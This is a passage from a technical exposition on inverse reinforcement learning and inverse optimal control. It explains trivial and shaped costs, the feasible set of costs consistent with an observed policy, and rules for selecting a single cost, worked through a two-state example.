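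*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) covers this transition-based version. Two rewards give the same total along every possible trajectory exactly when, on the transitions the agent can reach, they differ by a term of this form with u zero in the starting states. On unreachable transitions, the rewards can be anything. So if no policy can reach part of the environment from the start, and the observer requires optimality only from the start, there are more trivial costs than counted above.

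### When costs depend only on the state

A state-only cost is the same for every action in a state, so for it to be trivial, u(s) − γ·E[u(s')] must also be the same for every action. In the example, w = x requires u(1)/2 = u(1) − u(2)/2, so u(1) = u(2), and y = z gives the same equation. The only trivial state-only costs in this example are therefore the constants.

That depends on the agent being able to influence where it goes. If *stay* and *move* had the same effect in each state, no choice would matter, so every state-only cost would be trivial. Amin and Singh show that constants are the only state-only rewards that leave an agent indifferent in every environment.

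Restricting to state-only costs reduces the space of trivial costs from two dimensions to one, but for some policies it leaves only trivial costs. If an agent stays in both states, its values are V(1) = 2c(1) and V(2) = 2c(2). Staying in state 1 is optimal only if V(1) ≤ V(2), and staying in state 2 is optimal only if V(2) ≤ V(1). So c(1) = c(2), and the only state-only costs that make this policy optimal are trivial. The same is true of the policy that moves from both states.

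The obvious explanation for staying put is that moving costs more. With w = y = 0 and x = z = 1, staying costs 0, moving costs 1, and "stay in both" is the only optimal policy. But this cost depends on the action, so an observer who considers only costs that depend on the state alone will never find it.

### From the zero cost to ill-posedness

Papers on the inverse problem often mention the zero cost and then conclude that the problem is ill-posed. The full argument has four premises.

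1. The observer accepts any cost for which the observed policy is optimal.
2. Every policy is optimal under the zero cost.
3. The observed policy is also optimal for some non-trivial cost.
4. No transformation that the observer regards as harmless turns zero into a non-trivial cost.

The first two premises imply that the zero cost is an acceptable answer whatever the data. The third implies that there is a second answer, and the fourth implies that the observer cannot treat the two as the same answer written differently. The problem therefore fails Hadamard's uniqueness requirement, even if answers that differ only by a change of units count as the same.

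The proof above establishes premise 2. Premise 4 is hard to dispute, because multiplying zero by a positive number gives zero, and adding a trivial cost to zero gives a trivial cost. Any transformation that took zero to a non-trivial cost would change which policies are optimal.

Premise 3 needs checking case by case. It holds for the observed policy in the example, which is optimal for w = 2, x = 1, y = 0 and z = 1. It fails for "stay in both" when the observer allows only costs that depend on the state alone. The answer is then unique up to a constant but still useless, because under that cost the agent is indifferent to what it does.

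The remaining premise, premise 1, is the one researchers give up in practice. They require the cost to do more than fit the behaviour, for example by setting a minimum margin or a particular form of cost. Amin and Singh also require a method to find the right reward only when the true reward is non-trivial. An agent with a trivial reward can behave in any way, including exactly like an agent with real preferences, so a method guaranteed to recognise the first agent would have to misjudge the second. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't remove the need for this restriction, because zero satisfies the conditions in all of them.

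### Why not just exclude zero?

A rule that forbids only the zero cost still allows other trivial costs. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) gives the example of a reward that equals one divided by the number of state-action pairs for every pair. Its entries add up to 1, so requiring a total of 1 would exclude zero but allow this constant reward. According to the paper, a linear-programming solver may return such a reward, depending on its objective or on how it breaks ties.

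Suppose, then, that the observer manages to exclude every trivial cost. Let the observed policy π pick one action per state, and consider the cost

c(s,a) = 0 if a = π(s), and c(s,a) = 1 otherwise.

Following π costs nothing from any state, and no policy can have a negative total cost, so π is optimal. A policy that ever gives another action a positive probability in some state has a positive expected total cost from that state, so it isn't optimal. The observed policy π is therefore the *unique* optimal policy, and the cost is not trivial. In the example, this cost is w = 1, x = 0, y = 0 and z = 1.

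The policy does not determine a unique cost. The second agent from the first section, with w = 2, x = 3, y = 0 and z = 1, has the same policy, but its margins are 0.5 for staying in state 1 and 2.5 for moving from state 2, whereas both margins are 1 under the new cost. Changing the units multiplies both margins by the same number, and adding a trivial cost leaves them unchanged because it raises Q(s,a) and V(s) equally. So no combination of these changes turns one cost into the other. Both costs are non-trivial and make the policy optimal, but they imply different amounts that the agent would give up to avoid each departure from it.

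The new cost is also useless for prediction. Its definition does not use the transition probabilities, so π remains the unique optimum in any environment with the same states and actions. The cost is just the policy written as a table of zeros and ones. When the passage from 1 to 2 deteriorates, it therefore gives the same wrong prediction for the second agent as a copy of the policy would.

Whether that matters depends on what the inferred cost is for. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when the aim is imitation, the inferred preferences needn't match the demonstrator's true intentions as long as they help the imitator. The zero-one cost then works in the original environment, but the zero cost is useless, because an agent trained on it has no reason to pick the observed policy over any other. Neither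 cost works if the aim is to understand the demonstrator.

Excluding trivial costs also gives no test of whether the agent is optimising anything, because every policy that picks one action per state is optimal for some non-trivial cost. Suppose someone chooses the action for each state by tossing a coin once, then follows that policy forever. The construction still gives a non-trivial cost for which this policy is uniquely optimal.

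Mixed policies are a partial exception. If a policy leaves one action unused in one state, putting a cost of 1 on that action in that state and 0 on everything else makes the policy optimal, though perhaps not uniquely. If a policy gives every action a positive probability in every state, all the margins must be zero, so only trivial costs make it optimal. This assumes the agent is exactly optimal, and an agent could randomise for reasons other than indifference between actions.

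Restricting the form of the cost makes the claim testable. In the example, no non-trivial state-only cost makes "stay in both" optimal, so observing that policy would refute the claim that the agent is optimising such a cost. But the observer couldn't tell which part of the claim was wrong. The agent might not be optimising, or it might be optimising a cost that penalises moving.

The problem is harder if the observer must also learn how the agent's choices depend on its costs. According to Skalse and Abate, Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that if the observer learns both at once from a single stream of data and favours jointly simple explanations, some degenerate solutions always remain.

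### The same solutions in continuous time

Control engineers find the same costs in systems that change continuously, such as a walking robot. The state q changes at the rate f(q,a), where a is the control. The cost per unit of time, L(q,a), is called the Lagrangian, and the agent minimises its integral over the time taken to reach a target.

Rouot and Lasserre (2017), in *On inverse optimal control via polynomial optimization*, certify that a trajectory is optimal with a function φ(t,q) that plays the role of u. It must be zero on the target at the final time, and it must satisfy

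L(q,a) + ∂φ/∂t + ∇φ·f(q,a) ≥ 0

everywhere, with equality along the observed trajectory. The last two terms on the left are the rate at which φ changes as the system moves. They correspond to the difference γ·E[u(s')] − u(s) in the discrete slack.

Rouot and Lasserre list several ways this problem is ill-posed. One is again the zero cost, because L = 0 and φ = 0 satisfy the conditions for any trajectory.

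Another such cost uses a conserved quantity. If the dynamics force every feasible trajectory to satisfy some equation g(q,a) = 0, then L = g² is zero along all of them, and φ = 0 certifies any trajectory as optimal. Suppose a vehicle can travel only at speed 1. The Lagrangian (speed² − 1)² penalises only speeds the vehicle can't travel at, though it looks like a preference for speed 1. In an MDP, the nearest equivalent is a cost on transitions that the agent can never reach.

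The third, called "total variations", corresponds to the debts. Take any smooth function ψ(q) that is zero on the target, and let L = −∇ψ·f, the rate at which ψ falls along the trajectory. Since ψ is zero at the end, the integral of L equals ψ at the start, so every route from a given start to the target has the same cost. The paper pairs this Lagrangian with φ = −ψ, which appears to be a sign error, since the paper's conditions require φ = ψ.

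*Inverse optimal control with polynomial optimization* (Pauwels, Henrion and Lasserre, 2014) gives an example of this type. A point with position q moves on the line between −1 and 1 and must reach 0. The control is its velocity a, and the Lagrangian is L = −2qa, the rate at which q² falls. Starting from 0.5, going straight to 0 costs 0.25. Going out to 1 first costs −0.75 and returning from 1 to 0 costs 1, so the total is also 0.25.

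Pauwels and colleagues also give a counterpart of the zero-one cost. A point in the plane starts at (−1, 0) and travels to the origin at velocity (1, 0), the fastest route available. Its true Lagrangian is 1, so the total cost is the travel time. But the same trajectory is also optimal for L = ‖a − (1,0)‖², the squared distance between the control a and the observed control. Unlike the trivial costs, which don't depend on the data, this Lagrangian is built entirely from the observed control, and Pauwels and colleagues note that it captures only a constant of that particular trajectory.

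When there are only finitely many measurements, a cost function can be built to fit them even if they follow no regular pattern. For each measurement, Pauwels and colleagues multiply the squared distance from the recorded state by the squared distance from the recorded control, then take the product of these terms over all measurements. This product is never negative and is zero at every recorded point, so it fits any such set of measurements perfectly, including the noise. They compare this to overfitting in statistics.

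One motivation for this work is the study of human walking. Rouot and Lasserre say it is an open question whether people follow any optimisation principle when they walk. If the Lagrangian L could be any function, finite recordings of any gait would fit such a principle. They search only a limited family of Lagrangians, so the fit can be poor. If it stays poor as their approximation improves, they suggest concluding that the family is probably too small.

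## The whole set of costs that fit, and how much they disagree

The feasible set of a policy is the set of all cost functions for which that policy is optimal. It includes every trivial cost and the zero-one cost that just restates the policy. In the two-state example, it also includes the costs of both agents from the first section (x = 1 and x = 3). The Bellman inequalities are simple enough that one formula describes the whole set. The formula shows how many numbers remain free and which of them matter when someone uses the inferred cost.

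### A closed convex cone

If a cost fits, any positive multiple of it also fits, because scaling the costs scales every margin by the same factor. If two costs fit, their sum also fits, because its margins are the sums of theirs. A set with these two properties is a convex cone. The cone is also closed, meaning that the limit of any convergent sequence of costs that fit also fits, because a limit of non-negative margins is non-negative. Kamoutsi and colleagues prove that the set of costs that fit is also a closed convex cone when states and actions are continuous.

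If a cost is trivial, so is its negative, and both fit. The cone therefore contains whole lines through zero, so it lacks the sharp tip that cones usually have there. In the example, these lines fill a plane.

As a result, averaging doesn't help. If several methods each return a cost that fits the policy, their average also fits, so checking the average against the policy can't reveal whether any of the original costs was wrong. The cone also extends to infinity. Amin and Singh bound it by setting a minimum and a maximum for every reward, which turns the feasible set into a convex polytope, a bounded body with flat faces. However, the observer chooses these limits rather than inferring them from the agent's behaviour.

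### One formula for every cost that fits

Suppose that the observed policy π is deterministic, meaning that it picks a single action in each state. A cost fits exactly when it has the form

c(s,a) = u(s) − γ·E[u(s')] + d(s,a),

where u is any function of the state, d(s,a) = 0 for the action that π takes, and d(s,a) ≥ 0 for every other action. In other words, every cost that fits is a trivial cost plus a non-negative surcharge on the unused actions.

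Every cost that fits has this form. Rearranging the definition of the margin gives the formula, with u as the value function V of the observed policy and d as the margins.

For the converse, let u and the non-negative surcharges be arbitrary. An agent that follows π never incurs a surcharge, so it incurs only the trivial cost, which adds up to u(s) from state s. Therefore V = u, the margin of each action is its surcharge, and no margin is negative. Different choices of u and d also give different costs, because u and d can be recovered from the cost by computing V and the margins.

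In the example, let p be the surcharge on staying in state 1 and q the surcharge on moving from state 2. Then

w = u(1)/2 + p, x = u(1) − u(2)/2, y = u(2)/2, z = u(2) − u(1)/2 + q.

The first agent's costs, w = 2, x = 1, y = 0 and z = 1, correspond to u(1) = 1, u(2) = 0 and p = q = 1.5.

With n states and k actions, the formula has n free numbers in u and n(k − 1) surcharges, for a total of nk, which is also the number of costs in the table. The cone therefore has as many dimensions as the space of all costs. The policy rules out a region of that space, but it doesn't fix any cost or combination of costs. For the first agent, each of the four costs can independently rise or fall by up to 0.5, and the observed policy stays optimal.

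Other kinds of information do reduce the dimension. If a receipt shows that x = 1, the dimension falls from four to three. A mixed policy also reduces it if the agent is exactly optimal, because each additional action the agent uses in a state sets one surcharge to zero.

### At most two bits

Every cost function has at least one optimal deterministic policy, so the feasible sets of the kⁿ deterministic policies together cover the space of costs. Two of these sets overlap only on boundaries where two actions tie and some surcharge is zero. Every cost function off these boundaries belongs to exactly one set.

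We can draw the division for the example in a plane. Subtracting a trivial cost never changes which policies are optimal, so we only need to consider costs with w = p, x = 0, y = 0 and z = q, where p and q can now have either sign.

| Optimal policy | Costs for which it is optimal |
|---|---|
| move from 1, stay in 2 (observed) | p ≥ 0 and q ≥ 0 |
| stay in both | p ≤ 0 and p + q ≥ 0 |
| move from both | q ≤ 0 and q ≤ 3p |
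| stay in 1, move from 2 | p + q ≤ 0 and q ≥ 3p |

These are four wedges that meet at the origin, where all four policies are optimal. An observer who sees the policy learns which wedge the cost is in, but not where in the wedge it is.

The optimal policy picks out one of kⁿ regions, so it provides at most log₂(kⁿ) = n·log₂k bits of information about the costs, which is 2 bits in the example. The observer gains the full 2 bits only if all four regions seemed equally likely beforehand. Specifying four costs to one part in a thousand takes about 40 bits. With ten states and four actions, the policy provides at most 20 bits about 40 costs, or half a bit per cost.

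### Scale, shaping and surcharges

Not all of this ambiguity matters equally. The duality identity from the section on optimality conditions, with u = V, becomes

total cost of any policy − total cost of the observed policy = Σ μ(s,a)·d(s,a),

where μ is the occupancy measure of the policy being compared. Each surcharge is therefore the price of one departure from the observed policy, and the sum adds up the departures, each discounted according to when it happens. The function u has no effect on the difference. Multiplying the cost by a positive number multiplies all differences by that number and leaves their order unchanged.

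So the nk dimensions consist of n for u, one for the overall scale, and n(k − 1) − 1 for the ratios between surcharges. With ten states and four actions, these counts are 10, 1 and 29. In the example they are 2, 1 and 1, and the last dimension is the ratio of q to p. This ratio is 1 for the first agent and 5 for the agent with x = 3, which has p = 0.5 and q = 2.5.

Changing u is called potential shaping. The name comes from the forward problem, where designers add extra rewards to guide an agent while it is learning and need to be sure that the hints won't change what it should eventually do. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell gave the guarantee in 1999. As Skalse and Abate report it, two rewards that differ by potential shaping have the same optimal policies for any transition probabilities and any starting distribution. For costs, shaping adds

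u(s) − γ·u(s')

to the cost of going from s to s'. As with trivial costs, the added terms cancel along any trajectory and leave only u(s₀), whatever the transition probabilities are. The guarantee therefore holds in every environment with the same discount factor. What reassures a designer is a problem for the observer, because no behaviour in any of those environments can reveal u.

The theorem uses the next state s' that actually occurs, whereas costs that depend only on the state and action must use the expected value E[u(s')]. In a deterministic environment the two forms give the same costs, because the action determines the next state, but they can differ once the environment changes.

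Shaping also covers only part of the feasible set. The cost (w, x, y, z) = (1, 1, 0, 0) gives p = q = 0.5. Raising w to 2 raises p to 1.5 and keeps the observed policy optimal. Shaping can't produce this change because it never changes a margin.

Amin and Singh classify the ambiguity by its cause, for rewards that depend only on the state:

- A constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, including the observed one.
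- Rescaling a reward, or adding a constant to it, leaves behaviour unchanged everywhere.
- Two rewards may agree on the observed policy even though they would lead to different behaviour in another environment.

Amin and Singh call the ambiguity "representational" when it comes from constant rewards or rescaling, and "experimental" when it comes from observing too little. They prove that two state-only rewards lead to the same optimal policies in all environments exactly when they have the same standard form. The standard form of a constant reward is zero, and any other reward is shifted and rescaled so that its minimum is 0 and its maximum is 1. For example, (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). They regard representational ambiguity as superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents, and use further environments to reduce experimental ambiguity.

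Shaping has no category of its own in this scheme. Its classification depends on which variables the cost function can use. If costs can depend on the actual transition and the discount factor is fixed, shaping is representational, because no environment can reveal it. If costs can depend only on the state and action, a change of environment can reveal it.

### A cost that fits and then fails

Suppose the true cost is (1, 1, 0, 0) and the observer infers (1, −1, 2, 4). Both have surcharges p = q = 0.5 and differ only in u, which is (1, 0) for the true cost and (1, 4) for the inferred one. In the original environment, the four deterministic policies have the same order under both costs, with the same differences between their totals.

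Now suppose the two actions in state 1 swap effects, so that *stay* leads to state 2 and *move* leaves the agent in state 1. The cost of each named action does not change.

| Action in 1 | Action in 2 | True total from 1 | True total from 2 | Inferred total from 1 | Inferred total from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay | stay | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| stay | move | 4/3 | 2/3 | 4 | 6 |
| move | stay | 2 | 0 | −2 | 4 |
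| move | move | 2 | 1 | −2 | 3 |

Under the true cost, the agent should now use *stay* in both states, which gives a total cost of 1 from state 1 and 0 from state 2. An agent that minimises the inferred cost uses *move* in both. If it starts in state 1, it remains there forever, at a true total cost of 2 instead of 1, and if it starts in state 2, it leaves. No policy has a higher true cost from either starting state.

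The debt interpretation of trivial costs explains what went wrong. Compared with the true cost, the inferred cost is 2 lower for moving from state 1 and 2 higher for every step the agent stays in state 2. In the original environment, moving led to state 2, where the later increases exactly repaid the reduction. After the swap, the agent gets the reduction at every step and never reaches state 2, so it never repays the debt.

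If the observer had defined the same shaping on actual transitions, the cost reduction of 2 would have applied to any move from state 1 to state 2, whichever action caused it. Using *stay* in state 1 would then have cost 1 − 2 = −1 immediately and 4 from state 2 onward, for a discounted total of −1 + 0.5·4 = 1. Remaining in state 1 would have cost a total of 2, so the agent would have chosen correctly.

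A surcharge can do the same kind of damage without shaping. Raising w from 1 to 3 does not change the optimal policy in the original environment. After the swap, however, the only way out of state 1 costs 3, while staying there costs 2 in total.

#### Costs that depend on the next state

The observer cannot infer a cost for every transition. In the original environment, *stay* never led from state 1 to state 2, so the cost of that transition could be anything.

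The problem remains even when every transition is possible. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proves that a reward can match the true reward's average for every state and action in the old environment and still have any averages we choose in the new environment wherever the transition probabilities have changed. For each state and action where they have changed, the reward must satisfy only two linear equations, one for the old average and one for the new. These equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions are linearly independent.

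For instance, suppose an attempt to move from state 1 succeeds with probability 0.25 and costs 1 on average. A cost of 301 for a success and −99 for a failure gives this average, since 0.25·301 − 0.75·99 = 1. If the probability of success rises to 0.26, the average cost becomes 5.

The theorem puts no limit on the size of the rewards. In this example, the two costs must differ by 400 to move the average by 4 when the probability changes by only 0.01. An observer with reason to think costs are moderate can rule out such solutions, which gives real protection when the environment changes only slightly.

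Skalse and Abate point out that this construction is impossible if rewards depend only on the state and action, because reward then can't be redistributed between next states. But that restriction doesn't guarantee transfer, since both costs in the swap example satisfy it.

#### A more patient agent

Two costs that are equivalent under one discount factor can also stop being equivalent under another. Skalse and Abate prove that potential shaping with one discount factor is not guaranteed to preserve optimal policies under another, however close the two factors are, unless the agent's actions have no effect on which state comes next.

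The same pair of costs illustrates this in the original environment. Under the true cost (1, 1, 0, 0), moving from 1 and staying in 2 is optimal for every discount factor above zero. Under the inferred cost (1, −1, 2, 4), this policy is optimal only up to γ = 2/3. At 2/3 the inferred cost is trivial, with u(1) = 3 and u(2) = 6, so every policy is optimal. Above 2/3 the optimal policy is to stay in 1 and move from 2, the reverse of the observed policy. With γ = 0.9, the true total cost is 10 for staying in state 1 forever and 1 for moving to state 2 and staying there.

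### When should two costs count as the same?

Whether the disagreement among these costs matters depends on what the cost will be used for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* treats both the data and the intended use as functions of the reward. The data are sufficient for a use if any two rewards that produce the same data also give the same result in that use. Two costs can therefore be equivalent for one use but not for another.

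| Standard | Does an observed optimal policy guarantee it? |
|---|---|
| The costs are equal | No |
| The costs are equal up to a constant | No |
| They rank all policies in the same order | No, except in special cases |
| They have the same optimal policies | Only if the observer knows that every unused action is strictly worse |
| They have the same optimal policies after a change of environment | No |

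Scaling alone is enough to break the first two standards, which are stricter than most uses require.

#### The same ranking of policies

Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by positive scaling, potential shaping, and shifts of reward between possible next states that leave the average reward for each state and action unchanged. When costs depend only on the state and action, there is nothing to shift between next states, so only scaling and shaping remain. These preserve the ranking because, by the identity for total costs, it depends on the ratios of the surcharges, which neither scaling nor shaping changes.

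An optimal policy doesn't determine the ratios. Under (1, 1, 0, 0), an agent that starts in state 1 has a total cost of 4/3 if it always moves and 2 if it always stays. Raising z to 3 keeps the observed policy optimal but raises the total cost of always moving to 10/3, so always staying becomes the better of these two imperfect policies. This matters in practice because, as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* notes, learning algorithms often can't guarantee finding an optimal policy.

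Skalse and Abate show that, unless the environment has one state and two actions, there are two rewards with the same full set of optimal policies that rank the other policies differently. With one state and two actions there is only one surcharge, so there are no ratios to determine. The optimal policies can also determine the ranking in a larger environment if all but one of the surcharges are zero. Suppose the agent in the example sometimes stays in state 1 and sometimes moves, always stays in state 2, and would be strictly worse off moving from 2. Then p = 0 and q > 0, which determines the whole ranking.

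#### The same optimal policies

A single observed optimal policy doesn't determine which other policies are optimal, because the agent may have chosen it from several equally good ones. For example, the zero cost fits the observed policy because it makes every policy optimal.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* avoids this by assuming that the observed policy takes every optimal action with positive probability, which it calls "maximally supportive". Unused actions must then be strictly worse than used ones, so their surcharges in the formula for the feasible set must be greater than zero instead of at least zero. The remaining costs all have the same optimal policies, and they include the zero cost only if the agent uses every action in every state. Skalse and Abate add that this is the only way of choosing among optimal actions that always reveals the full set of optimal policies.

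The assumption is strong, because an agent with two equally good routes to work may always take the same one. If the aim is only to find a good policy, though, getting it wrong does little harm. An observer who wrongly treats a tied action as worse will infer a cost that rules out some optimal policies, but any policy that is optimal under the inferred cost is also optimal under the true one.

Without the assumption, we can't sort costs into equivalent groups by whether they share an optimal policy. The zero cost shares an optimal policy with the cost (1, 1, 0, 0) and also with a cost for which only the reverse policy is optimal, but the two nonzero costs have no optimal policy in common.

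The paper also assumes that the agent's policy depends only on which actions are optimal. Without this assumption, an agent with two equally good actions could choose the first with a probability whose digits, in principle, encode its entire reward function. An observer would normally make the same assumption without noticing.

### Measuring the disagreement

These standards only determine whether two costs count as the same. Skalse and Abate also define a family of distances between rewards, called STARC ("standardised reward comparison") metrics. A STARC metric removes the effects of shaping, rescales each reward to a standard size, and then measures how far apart the results are. Skalse and Abate prove that a small distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. Regret here is the true loss from choosing between policies with the wrong reward, relative to the full range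 of possible totals.

One way to remove shaping is to subtract the trivial cost whose u is the value function of some fixed policy. If that policy is the observed one, the remainder is exactly the table of surcharges. Two tables can be compared by dividing each by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, then taking half the Euclidean distance between the results. This gives a number between 0 and 1.

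By this measure, the agents with x = 1 and x = 3 are 0.29 apart. Two non-trivial costs in the feasible set can be at most about 0.71 apart, which happens when one puts a surcharge only on staying in state 1 and the other only on moving from state 2. They can't be a distance of 1 apart, because every surcharge would need to have opposite signs in the two costs, and costs that fit the same policy have no negative surcharges.

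That limit applies only in the original environment. The costs (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 2, 4) are at distance 0 there, but after the two actions in state 1 swap effects, the distance is 0.79, now measured relative to the policy that uses *stay* in both states. Skalse and Abate prove that if rewards can depend on the next state, then after any change in the transition probabilities, even in a single state, some pair of rewards that fit the old behaviour equally well will be at distance 1 or arbitrarily close to it.

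## Choosing one cost: normalisation, margins and restricted forms

An observer who needs a single cost function must supplement the Bellman inequalities with a selection rule or an assumption about the agent's true cost. A selection rule picks one member of the feasible set because it is simple, convenient or safe. One possible assumption is that the cost depends only on the state.

Identifying the true cost requires an assumption. The two agents from the first section, with x = 1 and x = 3, have the same policy in the same environment, so they have the same feasible set. Any rule that starts from this set returns the same cost for both agents and is wrong about at least one of them. Assuming that moving costs the same in both directions, so that x = z, rules out the second agent. If that assumption is false, the inferred cost will be wrong, and the observed policy won't reveal the mistake.

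A constraint such as "every cost lies between −1 and 1" is an assumption if the observer has seen a price list, and otherwise it is just a choice of units.

### The largest total margin

Ng and Russell's rule prefers costs under which departures from the observed policy are expensive. For each state, it takes the smallest margin among the unused actions, and it makes the sum of these as large as possible. Without a limit, the sum could grow forever by scaling, so Ng and Russell bound every cost. They also subtract a penalty on the size of the costs, weighted by a number λ, because they prefer simple cost functions with many zeros. For a state-only cost c(s), the problem is to maximise

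Σ min [Q(s,a) − V(s)] − λ·Σ |c(s)|,

where both sums run over states and the minimum runs over unused actions. No margin may be negative, and every c(s) must lie between −c_max and c_max. The minimum and the absolute values look nonlinear, but a few extra variables turn the problem into a linear program.

In the two-state example with state-only costs, both margins equal (c(1) − c(2))/2. With c_max = 1, the objective is therefore

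c(1) − c(2) − λ·(|c(1)| + |c(2)|).

Raising c(1) from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the total margin and λ to the penalty, and so does lowering c(2) from 0 to −1. If λ is below 1, the program returns c(1) = 1 and c(2) = −1. If λ is above 1, it returns zero for both. In their final program, Ng and Russell leave the factor γ out of the margins, which moves the threshold from 1 to 2. They noticed this switch to zero and suggested setting λ just below it, to get the simplest cost that still helps explain the policy.

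Every nontrivial state-only cost that fits the policy has c(1) > c(2), so scaling it and adding a constant turns it into the program's answer, (1, −1). If the true cost depends only on the state, the program has therefore identified it up to scale and an added constant. This is due entirely to the state-only assumption, since any other rule that avoids trivial costs would have done equally well.

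Now suppose the costs may depend on the action, so all four are unknown. The margins are w − (x + y)/2 for staying in state 1 and z − (3y − x)/2 for moving from state 2, and their sum is w + z − 2y. The cost x cancels, so without a penalty the program's objective does not depend on it. With a penalty, the program returns the following.

| λ | (w, x, y, z) | Margin in state 1 | Margin in state 2 |
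|---|---|---|---|
| between 0 and 1 | (1, 0, −1, 1) | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| between 1 and 2 | (0, 0, −1, 0) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| above 2 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The ratio of the second margin to the first determines how the agent ranks its imperfect policies. It is 1 for the first agent and 5 for the second. The program gives a ratio of about 1.7 or 3, depending on λ, which has nothing to do with the agent.

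The policy itself also provides no evidence for large margins, because an exactly optimal agent avoids an action that costs 0.01 more just as reliably as one that costs 10 more.

### The smallest change from a prior cost

Ahuja and Orlin's method for inverse linear programs starts from a prior cost, the observer's best guess before seeing the decision, and looks for the nearest cost that makes the observed decision optimal. They measured distance by either the sum of the absolute changes or the largest single change, and in both cases the search is itself a linear program.

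Suppose the guess in the two-state example is w = 0, x = 1, y = 0 and z = 1. Staying in state 1 then has cost 0 and leaving has cost 1, so the agent should stay, and the inequality 2w − x − y ≥ 0 fails by 1.

- If the observer minimises the sum of the changes, w rises to 0.5 and the other costs stay the same.
- If the observer minimises the largest change, w rises to 0.25, x falls to 0.75 and y falls to −0.25, while z can be anything from 0.75 to 1.25.

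According to the first answer, the observer had underestimated the cost of staying in state 1. According to the second, moving also costs less than expected and state 2 is mildly pleasant. Both answers fit the policy equally well. Erkin and colleagues' transplant study is of this type, so its result depends on their constraints and measure of change as well as on the patient's choice.

The rule tends to choose a cost with little or no margin. When the guess doesn't fit, the nearest cost that fits lies on the boundary of the feasible set, where some unused action is exactly as good as the observed one. In both answers above, the agent is indifferent between moving from state 1 and staying there. When the guess already fits, the rule returns it unchanged, and the observer learns only that the guess was possible.

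Starting from a prior guess at the cost doesn't always rule out the zero cost either. If the guess is w = −2, x = 1, y = 1 and z = 0, and the observer minimises the sum of squared changes, the nearest cost that fits is zero for all four actions.

### The least harmful mistake

If the true cost can't be identified, the observer can still ask which choice does the least damage in the intended use. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, take this approach and show that the best choice depends on the application and may lie outside the set of rewards compatible with the data.

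An observer may prefer a cost that the agent certainly doesn't have, as the two familiar agents show. Suppose the observer knows that w = 2, y = 0 and z = 1, and that x is either 1 or 3. The passage from 1 to 2 has deteriorated, so trying until it works costs 1.6·x in total. The observer has to choose for the agent between trying and staying, and wants to limit the worst loss. Staying may cost 4 in total, as before, or only 2 if w has fallen to 1.

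| Value of x that the observer uses | Worst loss if staying costs 4 | Worst loss if staying costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | try: 0.8 | try: 2.8 |
| 2 | try: 0.8 | stay: 0.4 |
| 3 | stay: 2.4 | stay: 0.4 |

With x = 1, the observer always tries, which is a costly mistake in the second case if the truth is 3. With x = 3, it always stays, which is a costly mistake in the first case if the truth is 1. With x = 2, it makes the safer choice in both cases, although neither agent has this cost. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* similarly plans with the average of a bounded part of the feasible set.

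This is a good reason to choose a cost, but it concerns consequences. The number 2 would mislead someone who wants to know the agent's cost of moving.

### Fixing the total slack

The methods so far can all return zero in some circumstances. Kamoutsi and colleagues exclude it with a normalisation constraint. They require that the slacks in the linear-programming form of the conditions integrate to 1 over all states and actions. In a finite MDP, this becomes

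Σ [c(s,a) − u(s) + γ·E[u(s')]] = 1, summed over all states and actions.

Each state-action pair counts equally in this sum, whether or not the agent ever takes that action. This matters because the slacks of the actions the agent takes are all zero.

The constraint is easiest to understand when the policy has to be optimal from every state. Then u is the value function V, the slacks are the margins, and the margins must add up to 1. Under a trivial cost every margin is zero, so no trivial cost satisfies the constraint.

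When the policy has to be optimal only from the start distribution, u is partly free, so we need to check separately that the constraint excludes the zero cost. Suppose c = 0. Any permitted u is at most the lowest total cost V*, which is zero, so u(s) ≤ 0 in every state. By complementary slackness, the average of u over the starting states equals the policy's total cost, which is also zero, so u is zero in every starting state. The slack of each action in such a state is then γ·E[u(s')]. Since slacks must be non-negative, u is also zero in every next state that the action can lead to. Repeating the argument shows that u is zero in every state reachable from the start. If all states are reachable, every slack is zero and the slacks can't sum to 1, so the constraint excludes the zero cost and, by the same argument, the other trivial costs.

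The argument breaks down when some state is out of reach. Suppose that the agent starts in state 2 and that *move* no longer works there, so both actions leave it in state 2. Let c = 0, u(2) = 0 and u(1) = −2/3. The slacks are:

- staying in state 1: 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3;
- moving from state 1: 2/3;
- either action in state 2: 0.

None of the slacks is negative, they add up to 1, and the slack of the action the agent takes is zero. The zero cost therefore satisfies the constraint, because the constraint includes slack in a state where u can take any sufficiently low value.

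Kamoutsi and colleagues state only that their constraint excludes constant costs, but even this requires the same condition. Their proof shows that u equals V* almost everywhere *under the start distribution*, then concludes that the slacks integrate to zero over the whole space. That step is valid if the start distribution covers the space, but the example shows that it can fail otherwise. Requiring optimality from every state repairs the step because it forces u = V.

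Even where it works, the constraint removes very little ambiguity. It fixes the scale and rules out the trivial costs. In the two-state example, the margins are 1.5 and 1.5 for the first agent and 0.5 and 2.5 for the second. Both pairs add up to 3, so either agent's costs satisfy the constraint after division by 3. The zero-one cost that merely encodes the policy also satisfies it after division by 2. Potential shaping is still possible, since it changes u and c together and leaves every slack unchanged. With ten states and four actions, the constraint reduces the dimension of the feasible set from 40 to 39.

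The constraint is still useful in computation. Kamoutsi and colleagues approximate c and u by combinations of known basis functions and search for the combination that violates the optimality conditions by the smallest amount ε. Without the constraint, c = 0 and u = 0 would always be a solution with ε = 0. They prove that the smallest ε is small if the basis functions can closely approximate both the true cost and its value function. A small ε means that the observed policy is close to optimal for the inferred cost, but the inferred cost may still be far from the true one, because any other normalised cost for which the policy is optimal would also achieve ε = 0.

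### A restricted form that works

Kalman's assumption about the form of the cost was much stronger, and in the simplest case it gives a unique answer. Let x now be the position of an object on a line, and let v be the control, which moves the object to

x' = x + v.

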